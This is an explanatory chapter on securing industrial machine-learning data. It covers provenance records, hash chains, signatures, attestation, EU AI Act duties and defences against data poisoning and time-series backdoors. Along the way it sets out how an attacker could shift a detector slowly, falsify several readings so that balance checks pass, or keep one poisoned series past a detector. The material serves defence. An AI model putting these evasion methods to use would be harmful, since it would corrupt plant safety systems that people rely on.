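To decide whether a tank's level has really risen or somebody has been shifting the readings, an engineer needs to know where the readings came from and who has handled them since. Engineers call a record of this history provenance. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. People can use that information to judge how reliable the data is.

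The table compares provenance with some other properties that people often confuse with it.

| Property | What it means for a reading of 612 mm | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the 612 since a certain moment | The value may already have been false at that moment |
| Authenticity | The reading came from the tank's own level sensor | The sensor may be dirty |
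| Provenance | A record shows which devices, scripts and people handled the reading | The record may be incomplete or false |
| Truth | The water really stood at 612 mm | Somebody may have labelled a fault as "normal" |

A reading can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a dipstick measurement written on an unsigned scrap of paper may be true even though nobody can show where it came from.

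### A record for one day of tank readings

PROV is the W3C's family of provenance standards, and its records consist of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file or dataset. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person or organisation, bears some responsibility for what happened. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing data, lists the relations that connect entities, activities and agents, including "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from".

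The level sensor in the tank produces 86,400 readings a day. A record of one day's batch might look like this:

| Activity | Entity used | Entity generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Sensor's signal | Raw batch of 86,400 readings | Historian's administrator |
| Export | Raw batch | Exported file | Process engineer |
| Cleaning | Exported file | File of 86,100 readings | Data engineer |
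| Labelling | Cleaned file and alarm log | Labelled file | Data engineer |
| Joining | Labelled files for 365 days | Training set 12 | Data engineer |
| Training | Training set 12 | Detector 7 | Software vendor |

The record should also give the time of each activity, the version of each script and the reason for dropping 300 readings. Users of the merged SWaT file would have learned from such a record that the research team had removed three columns about data quality.

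The designer of a provenance system must choose how many readings share a single record. A separate record for every reading would take up more space than the readings themselves. With daily batches, however, one bad hour makes the whole day's readings suspect.

According to the documentation for prov, a Python library that handles these records, a PROV record is someone's account of what happened, and two people can record conflicting accounts. If the data engineer writes that the 300 readings were invalid, the record shows only that the engineer said so. An intruder who can edit the record can change that account, so the record needs protection too.

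### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An engineer can store a file's hash when exporting it and compute the hash again before training. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed.

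Anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who can replace both the file and its stored hash will escape notice. A digital signature prevents this:

1. The device that produces the data has a secret private key and a matching public key, which it shares.
2. The device computes the hash of a batch and uses the private key to turn it into a signature.
3. The receiver computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

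Someone without the private key can edit the batch but cannot produce a valid signature for the edited version. The receiver also needs a certificate to show whose public key it is. A certificate shared by 385 devices, like the one Dahlmanns and colleagues found, cannot show which device signed the batch.

Signing each batch of data separately does not reveal missing batches. If somebody deletes a batch that recorded a bearing failure, the signatures on the other batches remain valid.

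### A chain of three batches

A hash chain solves this by including each batch's hash in the calculation of the next. If *B_i* is batch *i* and *h* is the hash function, then:

H_i = h(H_{i−1}, B_i)

A toy hash function illustrates the effect. It starts with the previous batch's hash, or zero for the first batch. For each reading, it multiplies the current number by 7, adds the reading and keeps the last three digits. The first batch contains readings of 612 and 610 mm. The first reading gives 7 × 0 + 612 = 612, and the second gives 7 × 612 + 610 = 4,894, so the batch's hash is 894.

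Suppose someone later changes the first reading in the second batch from 610 to 700 mm so that a detector will learn to accept 700 mm as normal.

| Batch | Original readings | Original hash | Readings after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612, 610 | 894 | 612, 610 | 894 |
| 2 | 610, 611 | 687 | 700, 611 | 317 |
| 3 | 612, 613 | 560 | 612, 613 | 430 |

The edit also changes the hash of the third batch, although its readings are the same. Deleting the second batch would be visible too, because the chain would end in 703.

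The intruder could recalculate the whole chain and store the new hashes. The plant must therefore keep the final hash, 560, somewhere the intruder cannot reach, or sign it with a key the intruder does not have. An engineer who recalculates the chain and gets 430 then knows that something has changed, and can find the first altered batch if the earlier hashes are also safe.

A careful intruder could defeat the toy function by also changing the 611 in the second batch to 981, which would restore the hash of 687. Real hash functions make such compensating changes impractical to find.

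The reading could instead be false from the start. Suppose a false echo makes the sensor report 700 mm when the water stands at 610 mm, and the sensor signs 700. The archive then contains the same numbers as the edited one, and its hashes are 894, 317 and 430. These are now the original hashes, so every signature is valid, every comparison succeeds, and the chain protects the false reading from alteration just as it protects the true ones.

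### What device attestation adds

A plant may also want to know that the computer signing its batches is running the right software. Soldatos and Kyriazis (2021), the editors of *Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing*, include a chapter that proposes remote attestation for this purpose. It usually relies on a security chip called a trusted platform module:

1. The computer stores hashes of its software in protected registers on the chip.
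2. A verifier, such as the plant's security server, asks for a current report.
3. The chip signs the contents of the registers with a special key that a trusted third party has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

If an intruder has replaced the program that forwards tank readings, the new program's hash will not match the approved one. The basic method records software as it loads, so it can miss an attack that takes over an approved program while it is running. The chapter also describes control-flow attestation, which monitors how a program behaves as it runs. Property-based attestation is more flexible and checks only chosen properties of a device.

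The chapter goes too far when it recommends property-based attestation to guarantee that data is correct, because a gateway running approved software will still forward a dirty sensor's reading.

### Do plants need a blockchain?

An append-only ledger accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove old ones without detection. A plant could build a simple one from a hash chain by having its server sign the latest hash every day and send a copy to an outside auditor. A blockchain uses several computers, which each keep a copy of the chain and follow agreed rules for adding to it.

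The opening chapter of the book describes a blockchain designed for STAR, an EU-funded research project on AI in manufacturing. The project keeps raw sensor data in conventional storage, because blockchains handle large volumes badly and respond more slowly than ordinary databases. It uses the blockchain for descriptions of data sources, model settings and results. The chapter notes that earlier systems mostly tracked products and other assets, so recording the models is a useful addition. An engineer could use these records to check that nobody had altered a detector's parameters since training.

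Speed was one reason the team chose a permissioned blockchain, which only approved members can join. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes to add a block of transactions, and Ethereum took about 15 seconds when the chapter appeared. The team roughly estimated that it would need several hundred transactions a second and that permissioned blockchains could handle a few thousand. The system was at an early stage and the team had not yet measured its performance, so the chapter doesn't show how much delay it would add at a working plant or how much computing power it would use.

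Ledger capacity should not be a problem if the plant records batches of readings. If 10,000 sensors each reported once a second, recording every reading would overwhelm a ledger that handled 3,000 transactions a second. Recording one hash per sensor per hour would take fewer than three transactions a second. A year of hourly hashes for one sensor takes up about 280 kilobytes.

A more serious objection is that the ledger does not address most of the problems the chapter uses to justify it. The chapter attributes unreliable industrial data to heat and humidity, electrical noise, inaccurate sensors, dying batteries, and compromised devices or algorithms. A ledger can help when someone alters an algorithm after registration, but it would record the readings of a sensor with a dying battery without correcting them.

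The chapter also suggests storing a dataset's statistical properties on the blockchain, so that security staff can compare them with those of the data used for training. This could expose a large change made after registration, but a few false readings would barely move the average of a large dataset. A plain hash would reveal even a small change. Neither method would detect false readings already in the dataset at registration.

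A blockchain's security also depends on its design. STAR's computers reach agreement through Raft, a method that copes with machines that crash but does not guarantee correct agreement when an attacker controls some of them. The chapter argues that an attacker who controls a few computers cannot corrupt a blockchain, because a majority must agree to any change, but Raft alone does not guarantee this. Other parts of the system, such as signatures, would have to protect against such an attacker.

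A blockchain makes most sense when several organisations write to the same record and none trusts another to keep it, as might happen among the five water utilities that train a shared model. The chapter also gives having writers from different organisations as one reason to use a blockchain. A single plant can get most of the benefit from signed batches and an outside copy of the latest hash, with much less to maintain.

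### Finding every model that used a bad batch

Provenance can make poisoning harder even when it cannot prove that a reading is true. If the data historian accepts only batches signed with approved keys, someone with only network access cannot add any. The plant can also limit each key to certain data, so that a bearing supplier can submit only measurements of its own bearings. An attacker then has to steal a key, take over an approved device or deceive a sensor. An insider can still submit false data, but the record will show whose key signed it.

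Provenance records are probably most useful after somebody discovers a problem. Suppose an engineer learns in June that the tank's sensor read 30 mm too high from 3 to 17 March, which affects 15 daily batches. The record shows that training sets 12 and 13 contain those batches and that the vendor used these sets to train detectors 7 and 8. The vendor made detector 9 by training detector 8 further on other data, so detector 9 may have inherited the error. Without the record, the engineer would have to suspect every model trained since March or guess which ones were safe.

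Engineers can also work backwards from a model to its training data. If detector 8 misses an obvious fault, they can list all the batches it was trained on and look for what the suspicious ones have in common, as researchers did with the time stamps in the VirusTotal case. In a factory, the common factor might be a supplier, a gateway or a version of the export script.

The plant can then roll back to detector 6, which the vendor trained before the sensor failed. To do this, the plant must have kept the old model with its settings and alarm threshold. Detector 6 may be out of date, in which case the plant might have to rely on simpler checks until a new detector is ready.

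The book's warning that blockchains do not suit tasks that need rollback applies to the ledger's own entries. A plant could still return to an older model, because an engineer could add a new entry to record that detector 6 was back in service.

### Removing a batch's influence

How hard it is to remove a bad batch's influence from a trained model depends on the kind of model.

The tank detector from the previous section, which updates a running mean, is an easy case. A week of false readings at 530 mm raises its mean by 6 mm. Each later retraining keeps 80% of the old mean, so after ten retrainings on honest data the remaining error is:

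0.2 × 30 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.64 mm

An engineer who knows the false value and the date can subtract 0.64 mm. The correction is exact if the detector would have accepted the same honest readings without the attack.

Engineers cannot simply subtract a bad batch's effect from a neural network, because training adjusts the network's parameters many times and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. The surest method is to return to a copy of the model saved before the first bad batch and repeat the later training without that batch. If the vendor trained the model in one run on a shuffled archive, there may be no clean copy, in which case training has to start again.

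Either way, the plant needs the remaining data, the training code and its settings. It also has to recalculate anything else derived from the bad batch, such as the alarm threshold or the highest and lowest values used to rescale the readings. If a detector retrains only on readings it accepts, a poisoned version may have rejected good data. The plant can recover that data only if it stored the rejected readings and recorded which version rejected them.

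Removing one member's contribution from a federated model is harder still. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so a bad update affects all later updates, including those from honest sites. The coordinator would have to restore the model from before the bad update and ask the sites to repeat every later round. If secure aggregation hid the individual updates, the coordinator might not know which site to exclude.

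Machine unlearning is the removal of data's influence from a trained model. One approach is to train separate models in advance on different parts of the data, much as Liu and colleagues did with their three chip-design groups. If one group's data turns out to be bad, only that group's model needs retraining. Other methods adjust the finished model and remove the influence only approximately. Engineers then have to test whether the harmful behaviour has gone, which is difficult for a backdoor whose trigger they do not know.

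### The May 2025 guidance on AI data security

Government agencies have begun to recommend many of these measures. The US National Security Agency published guidance in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encouraged owners and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

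The guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends tracking where data came from in a signed, append-only database. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version, and a permanent change should become a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Before each training run, staff should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should stop the training and audit the database for changes. A plant can usually tolerate this delay, because its existing detector can keep running during the audit.

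The agencies also recommend signature methods that can withstand attacks by future quantum computers. This matters especially in industry, because a controller bought today may still be signing readings in 20 years.

Under the guidance, those who publish collections of outside data should attach a hash to each raw item so that users can check it when they download it. They should also certify, to the best of their ability, that the collection contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Customers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Developers of large general-purpose models should give similar assurances about their training data.

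Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the image there. According to the NSA and its partners, buying enough addresses to poison a collection can cost as little as $60. A hash of each image, taken when the list was made, would expose the replacement. This could matter to a factory whose inspection model was built from a general image model trained on such a collection.

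A certificate is weaker evidence than a hash because it covers only problems the supplier knows about. A bearing manufacturer with a badly calibrated gauge could in good faith sign a certificate for inaccurate measurements. A customer would learn more by also asking for the original measurements, the gauge's calibration date and a list of any values the manufacturer had changed. According to the guidance, signed information about a file's origin has the same limit, since it does not show whether the content is true.

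Some of its other advice fits industrial systems poorly. The agencies suggest that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack. But the attacker who moves the tank detector by 6 mm a week makes slow changes, and operators make an abrupt one when they raise the target level. The agencies also suggest that, if there are only a few poisoned examples, adding clean data can outnumber them. The 250-document study, published later that year, gives reason to doubt that this will remove a backdoor.

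### What the EU AI Act requires

The guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will impose legal duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider is usually the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a utility that builds its own detector can count as a provider.

Article 10 requires providers to have suitable data governance practices that cover the origin, collection and preparation of data, including labelling and cleaning. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article does not require hashes, signatures or a ledger, but a provider without provenance records would struggle to show where its data came from.

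Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says its requirements include measures to prevent data and model poisoning. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. It does not set a maximum amount of bad data or specify a test that a system must pass.

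The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that retrains only on readings it has accepted seems to have this kind of feedback loop.

How the article treats a dishonest supplier is less clear. Its general cybersecurity duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", but a supplier may be authorised to submit the records it falsifies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article more generally.

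Both articles were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The law firm Freshfields points out that the technical standards that providers need to show that they comply would not be ready in time.

| Industrial system | Treatment under the amended Act | Date |
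|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | High-risk under Annex III, with some exceptions | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment | High-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | Similar duties to come under the EU's Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| Model used only to optimise performance or for quality control unrelated to safety | Not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety | None |

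Whether the rules apply therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's amendment defines it as a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A model that warns of dangerous pressure in a water main would probably qualify, but one that forecasts next week's demand probably would not. The original Act's recitals, which explain its aims, exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity, so some of the attack detectors in the SWaT experiments might fall outside the rules if a utility used them only for that purpose.

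The amendment takes machinery out of the direct scope of Articles 10 and 15. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes that the effect will depend on the content of those requirements.

The duties generally apply to a system put into service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private water company could therefore install a detector in November 2027 and keep using it without its provider having to meet either article, although it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change in design.

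## Checking data before training and models before use

Data with a complete provenance record can still contain false readings, and the EU's rules do not specify a test for them. Engineers have two chances to catch a bad batch, first by checking the data before training and then by checking the finished model before anyone relies on it. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, which remove ordinary mistakes before anyone begins the slower ones.

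### Format, range and rate of change

A format test confirms that each record has a time stamp, a number and the right unit. A day's file from the tank's level sensor should contain 86,400 records, so a file with 86,100 needs an explanation. A range test rejects impossible levels, such as 1,500 mm in a tank 1,200 mm deep.

A rate-of-change test rejects readings that change faster than the equipment allows. If the tank has a floor area of 1.5 square metres and its inlet delivers at most 3 cubic metres an hour, the level can rise by at most 2 metres an hour, or about 33 mm a minute. The limit over one second is about 0.6 mm, which may be less than the sensor's ordinary jitter, so it is better to compare readings a minute apart. Because a working sensor jitters, a level that stays at exactly 612 mm for an hour probably comes from a frozen one.

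These tests catch unit errors, broken exports and crude tampering. They miss both an attacker who holds the reading at 530 mm and dirt that adds 30 mm.

Engineers should set aside records that fail a check instead of deleting them. A bearing that is about to fail may vibrate harder than the expected range allows. A script that deletes those readings would remove the examples a maintenance model needs.

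### A water balance, and how false readings can satisfy it

Physical balances compare several readings at once. In an hour when 2.0 cubic metres flow into the tank and 1.4 flow out, the level should rise by:

(2.0 − 1.4) / 1.5 = 0.4 metres

If the level sensor reports a rise of only 0.1 metres, 0.45 cubic metres of water are unaccounted for. The tank may be leaking, the level sensor may be sticking, or one of the flow meters may be wrong. The balance cannot show which, so an engineer has to find the cause before using that hour's data for training.

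Ordinary meter error would not explain the gap. If each flow meter is accurate to within 2%, the two errors together could change the expected rise by only about 0.045 metres, far less than the missing 0.3 metres.

Somebody who can also change a flow reading can close the gap:

| Readings | Inflow (m³) | Outflow (m³) | Expected rise (m) | Reported rise (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Pass |
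| Level falsified | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Fail |
| Level and outflow falsified | 2.0 | 1.85 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Pass |

Liu, Ning and Reiter found the same weakness in power grids. Engineers can make the attack harder by adding related readings to the balance. The water that leaves this tank enters the next one, which has its own level sensor, and the pump between them uses electricity. The attacker would have to falsify those readings too to keep the data consistent. The best reading to add is one that travels by a separate route, such as the electricity meter's record.

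Balance checks don't detect wrong labels. If the tank really overflows and somebody labels the recording as normal operation, every reading is true and the water balance may hold. To catch this, engineers have to compare the labels with alarm logs, maintenance orders and operators' notes.

### Removing outliers

Engineers cannot write a physical rule for every variable, so they also use statistics to measure what is typical in a dataset and discard the records that differ most from it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that this method assumes poisoned records lie far from clean ones, and that stronger attacks can easily violate this assumption.

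Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested the assumption on text classifiers protected by five common filters. One filter discarded examples far from the average of their class, and another discarded those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The researchers added poisoned examples designed to pass the filters, equal in number to 3% of the clean training examples. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a model that judged film reviews.

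Some of the poisoned examples got past the nearest-neighbour filter because the team had placed them close together. A few misfiled records near 700 mm get past a nearest-neighbour detector in the same way.

The test favoured the attacker, who knew the clean data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Koh and colleagues also found that older attacks, whose designers had ignored defences, failed against the same filters. Outlier removal is worth doing because it should catch many accidental errors and careless attacks, but a plant cannot assume that the remaining data are clean. Outlier removal also discards accurate readings when the process has changed.

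### Robust statistics and the ANTIDOTE detector

Another approach keeps every record but limits how much a few extreme ones can affect the result. For example, five level readings of 598, 600, 601, 603 and 700 mm have an average of 620 mm and a standard deviation of about 40 mm. The false 700 mm reading inflates the standard deviation so much that a test accepting anything within three standard deviations of the average would accept it.

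The median is 601 mm. The five readings differ from it by 3, 1, 0, 2 and 99 mm, and the median of those differences, known as the median absolute deviation, is 2 mm. The 700 mm reading is about 50 times that far from the median, so it is clearly an outlier.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) applied this idea to the internet-traffic detector they had poisoned a year earlier. The detector used principal component analysis, which an attacker can mislead by adding variation to the data. Their new version measured spread with the median absolute deviation instead and set its alarm threshold differently.

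Rubinstein and colleagues tested an ordinary detector and a robust one on traffic from Abilene, a US research network. Moderate poisoning made the ordinary detector little better than guessing. The robust one was much less affected, and it performed about as well as the ordinary one without poisoning. They also tried a slow attack that they called "Boiling Frog", in which the attacker added a little more traffic each week. Against the ordinary detector, it could hide as many attacks as the faster methods with far less added traffic.

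Robust statistics protect a dataset only if most of it is correct. An attacker who holds the level sensor's reading at 530 mm all week moves both the median and the average for that week to 530 mm. Robust statistics therefore work better on an archive with some bad hours than on data from a compromised sensor.

A robust method can also perform worse than a simpler one. In the SWaT tests by Ozbek and colleagues, contamination degraded the performance of the minimum covariance determinant, which is built on robust statistics, more than that of ordinary principal component analysis. Better tuning might have helped.

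### Separate partitions and a vote

Liu and colleagues' defence for chip layouts trained one network for each design group and combined the networks' outputs by vote. Engineers can apply the same idea without knowing who supplied each record by dividing the training data into many partitions, training a separate model on each, and taking the majority answer. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* lists an ensemble of models, proposed by Levine and Feizi in 2020, among the training methods meant to resist poisoning.

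Voting makes a mathematical guarantee possible. If a bad record can enter only one partition, it can change only one vote. When *n₁* models vote for the winning answer and *n₂* for the runner-up, the result is safe as long as the number of corrupted partitions *m* satisfies:

m < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose 50 models classify a reading, with 38 voting "normal" and 12 voting "fault". The margin is 26 votes, so an attacker would have to corrupt at least 13 partitions to force a tie. Engineers can therefore certify that no set of 12 bad records would have changed this answer.

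The certificate covers whether one answer is stable, not whether it is correct. If dirt added 30 mm to the level readings all year, all 50 models learned from bad data and may agree on the wrong answer. A reading on which the models split 26 to 24 has no protection, because one corrupted partition could produce a tie.

Sensor data complicates the counting, because many models train on overlapping windows. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, give the number of windows that an altered stretch of *k* readings enters, when each window contains *L* past readings and *H* future ones:

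L + H + k − 1

When each window holds 12 past and 12 future readings, one false value appears in 24 windows. If engineers assigned the windows to partitions at random, that value could reach 24 partitions, twice as many as the certificate in the example covers. So they should divide the archive by time before cutting it into windows. Each partition could, for example, take every fiftieth day of the year, with no window crossing midnight. The 46 minutes of misfiled attack data that did so much damage on SWaT would then usually fall into a single partition.

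Partitioning the data reduces accuracy, especially for rare events, because each model learns from about seven days of data instead of a year. If an archive contains 20 bearing failures, each recorded on a single day, at least 30 of the 50 models would be trained without any examples of one. Using fewer partitions gives each model more data but lowers the number of bad records that the vote can tolerate. The method looks practical for common conditions with plenty of data, but close to useless for the rare faults that a maintenance model is meant to find.

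### Finding backdoors in forecasting data

The strongest recent results on time-series data concern backdoors in forecasting models, where a trigger in the recent readings makes the model predict what the attacker chose.

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 existing defences to this problem and found that most barely worked. On one set of traffic data, a poisoned model's triggered forecasts differed from the attacker's target by 14.2 on average, where a larger gap means a safer model. Filters that discarded suspicious samples raised the gap to 15.2 at best. The best existing defence raised it to 22.4 but needed data known to be clean. Methods that looked for triggers while the model was in use did no better than chance against the same attack.

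Training error did not reveal the poisoned examples either, because the model learned them as easily as the clean ones within a few passes through the data. The team's method, TimeGuard, evaluates each variable separately and trains on the stretches it rates as reliable. It raised the gap to 39.3, while the error on ordinary forecasts rose only from 17.6 to 18.0.

In November 2026, Obioma and colleagues published SafeTime, a stronger method that searches for the pattern the attacker needs the model to learn. The attacker can vary the trigger, but the readings that follow it must deviate from normal in a consistent way, or the model will not learn the false forecast. SafeTime compares readings with those from the same time on other days, looking for unusual movements that recur more strongly than the plant's or city's daily routine would explain. When it finds a suspicious variable, it replaces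 the values that the model is supposed to predict with estimates calculated from the other variables. Engineers then train the model as usual.

The team tested it on traffic, weather and electricity data with six types of forecasting model. The table gives averages for two published attacks. "Effect" is the attack's success rate with the trigger minus its success rate without it.

| Training | Effect, BackTime attack | Change in ordinary error | Effect, TDBA attack | Change in ordinary error |
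|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, no defence | 0.644 | – | 0.185 | – |
| TimeGuard | 0.181 | +3.9% | 0.211 | +6.2% |
| SafeTime | 0.013 | −8.0% | 0.030 | −3.9% |
| Clean data | 0.115 | −10.7% | 0.207 | −6.0% |

The last row shows that TDBA's trigger moved the forecasts of models trained on clean data by 0.207, about as much as it moved those of poisoned models, so the TDBA columns provide little evidence about backdoor removal. The BackTime result provides much better evidence. SafeTime's developers ran the comparison themselves, although they used TimeGuard's official code and published settings.

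SafeTime was also tested against an attacker who knew the whole method and could run it on every candidate poison. It still flagged 351 of the 352 attacked variables, missing one electricity series. When the attacker restored the other 95 poisoned series to their clean values and left only the missed one poisoned, the backdoor survived almost intact. In one version, its effect fell from 0.565 to 0.559.

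Obioma and colleagues describe this as a big sacrifice for the attacker, who gave up 95 of 96 series. In a plant it might be no sacrifice, because somebody who has compromised a single level sensor never had access to the other 95. SafeTime did catch some attacks on a single series, but not all of them.

False alarms can also make forecasts worse. On clean weather data, SafeTime flagged 8 of the 21 variables, and the average forecasting error rose by 4.4%. For one type of model, it rose by 37%. In one test on poisoned weather data, SafeTime raised nine false flags and the ordinary error tripled. A plant with a few dozen dissimilar sensors may resemble the weather data more than the traffic data, where hundreds of similar sensors can substitute for one another.

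The method also relies on a daily cycle and on the attacker having left some variables alone. It might flag weekly maintenance, such as cleaning filters every Monday, as suspicious. SafeTime takes little computing time, since a typical run on the largest datasets took less than 14 minutes on one processor core. But it is designed to detect backdoors and is unlikely to find a mislabelled overflow or a sensor that somebody has shifted a little each week.

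### Tests before release

Because some bad data will pass every filter, the finished model also needs testing. The tests depend on a reference dataset that is kept out of retraining and that few people should be able to change. A plant could build this dataset from periods just after technicians had checked the instruments by hand, and include summer and winter, start-ups and cleaning. It can use one part of the data to set the alarm threshold and another to test the model with that threshold.

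A reference set that contains only normal operation is not enough. Kravchik and colleagues counted a poisoning attack as successful only if the detector raised no false alarms on normal validation data, so every detector they successfully poisoned would have passed a test limited to normal data.

Engineers also need to test the model on known faults by replaying recordings of, for example, an overflow, a stuck valve or a failing bearing and checking that it responds. An average score is a poor way to judge the results. If the old model caught 18 of 20 faults and the new one catches 17, the difference could be chance, but it matters a great deal if the newly missed fault is the overflow. The model should have to detect each of the most dangerous faults, which are also the ones an attacker would most want to hide.

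Comparing a new model with its predecessor can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but it can miss a series of small changes. In the earlier example, an attacker moved the tank detector's mean by 6 mm at each weekly retraining. If the plant rejects only models whose mean has moved by more than 20 mm since the previous version, it will accept every one of these models. If it instead compares each model with the last version an engineer approved, it will reject the fourth retrained model, whose mean has moved by 24 mm.

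None of these tests will expose a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test data, such as the one in Liu and colleagues' chip-layout network.

The next step after these tests is staged deployment. In the December 2025 guidance, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies recommend starting on equipment built for testing. Simple simulations are good enough at first because they allow quick changes. Operators can then move to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only afterwards to the working plant.

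Even there, a new model can run beside the old one for a while without controlling anything. A week may be enough for a demand forecast, but not for the guidance's fictional example, a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets include cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, which would take much longer to confirm.

### Who decides whether the process has changed?

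Filters, reference sets and comparisons with older models all measure departure from the past. This is a weakness because slow poisoning and real change can look the same in a sensor's history, as with the tank detector.

Evidence from another source can settle the question, such as a dipstick measurement, a work order for a new valve or an operator's record of a new target level.

The engineer responsible for that part of the process should decide, because they know what could have changed and can send someone to look. The data team can show when the change began and which models it affects, but it sees only the readings. The vendor should only advise, since it may know little about recent repairs. If no physical measurement or maintenance record explains the change, security staff should join the investigation. Until the engineer decides, the plant can keep the last approved model and tolerate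 its alarms.

An engineer's signature alone is a weak safeguard. If the engineer approves the tank's new mean every time it has moved by more than 20 mm, the attacker needs only three approvals, at 24, 48 and 72 mm, to reach the full 90 mm. Each approval should therefore require a fresh measurement taken without the sensor being checked.

Reviewing every update also takes too much time for a plant with 500 models that retrain every week, and people who approve hundreds of updates will soon stop reading them. The plant could accept small changes automatically and send a model for review only when its total change since the last approval exceeds a limit. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a study of poisoning with harmless-looking samples, estimates how many such samples an attacker would need against three types of detector, and estimates like these could help engineers set the limit. Retraining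 less often would also help where the process is stable enough.

### Limits on the model's authority

Since a poisoned model may still pass these checks, a plant should limit the harm a wrong output can cause. The water tank could have a float switch near the top that closes the inlet valve through its own wiring. The switch does not learn from data, so poisoning cannot change the level at which it acts. In Kravchik and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, the safety limits still shut the process down after the team had stopped the detector from raising alarms.

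This works only if the safety system is independent. If it reads the same level sensor as the model, one false reading can defeat both. Attackers can also target safety systems directly, as they did with the Triton malware, so operators have to protect them separately.

Fixed operating bounds act earlier. If a model recommends target levels, the controller can reject any outside 400 to 800 mm. Engineers should set these bounds from the equipment's design, because bounds that the plant recalculates from recent data could drift along with the model.

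The voluntary December 2025 guidance similarly recommends that operators keep people involved in critical decisions and restrict AI's active control of equipment, because trouble can escalate before anyone notices. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". One of the main points in the NSA's summary of the document (NSA, 2025) is that operators should add AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

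The agencies ask operators to protect their datasets from "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning" and to have people who know the process help select training data. The agencies give priority to protecting network diagrams, logic diagrams and similar engineering records. Those records would also help an attacker work out which readings to change together so that a balance check still passes.

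On failsafes, the guidance recommends that operators:

- define the performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI;
- make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- write down how to bypass or replace the model, and add its possible failures to existing safety and incident plans;
- log the model's inputs and outputs, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.

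It leaves each plant to choose its own thresholds. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the process by hand. They therefore need to practise manual operation regularly so that they can still do it in an emergency.

A threshold for reverting can fail when the model is an anomaly detector, because a detector that has learned to ignore an attack raises no alarms, just like a working detector when there are no anomalies. Engineers would have to repeat the known-fault trials while the detector is in service to tell the two cases apart.

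### What the limits do not contain

Safety systems and fixed bounds contain sudden physical harm best. They do much less about losses that build up inside the permitted range.

| What the poisoned model does | What limits the harm | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends overfilling the tank | Fixed bounds and the float switch | Levels that are wrong but permitted |
| Ignores an attack on the process | An independent shutdown | Damage below the shutdown limit, and lost production |
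| Misses wear on a pump | Scheduled inspections and a vibration limit | A shorter working life or an unplanned stop |
| Uses too much of a treatment chemical | A maximum dose | Higher costs every day |
| Passes one type of cracked part | Manual inspection of a sample | Defective parts reach customers |

Suppose a treatment process normally needs 1.5 milligrams of a chemical per litre, and the controller permits between 1.0 and 2.0. A poisoned model that sets the dose at 1.9 uses 27% more of the chemical while staying within the limits. Human reviewers may not catch this, because 1.9 looks reasonable. Operators would have to notice the extra cost or compare the dose with laboratory measurements of the water.

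Product quality is harder to protect. In a factory that makes 10,000 parts a day, five might have a type of crack that the inspection model has learned to accept. If staff also inspected 50 random parts a day by hand, they would take about 40 days on average to find the first cracked one. By then, about 200 cracked parts would have left the factory. Inspecting 500 parts a day would cut the wait to about four days but take ten times the labour.
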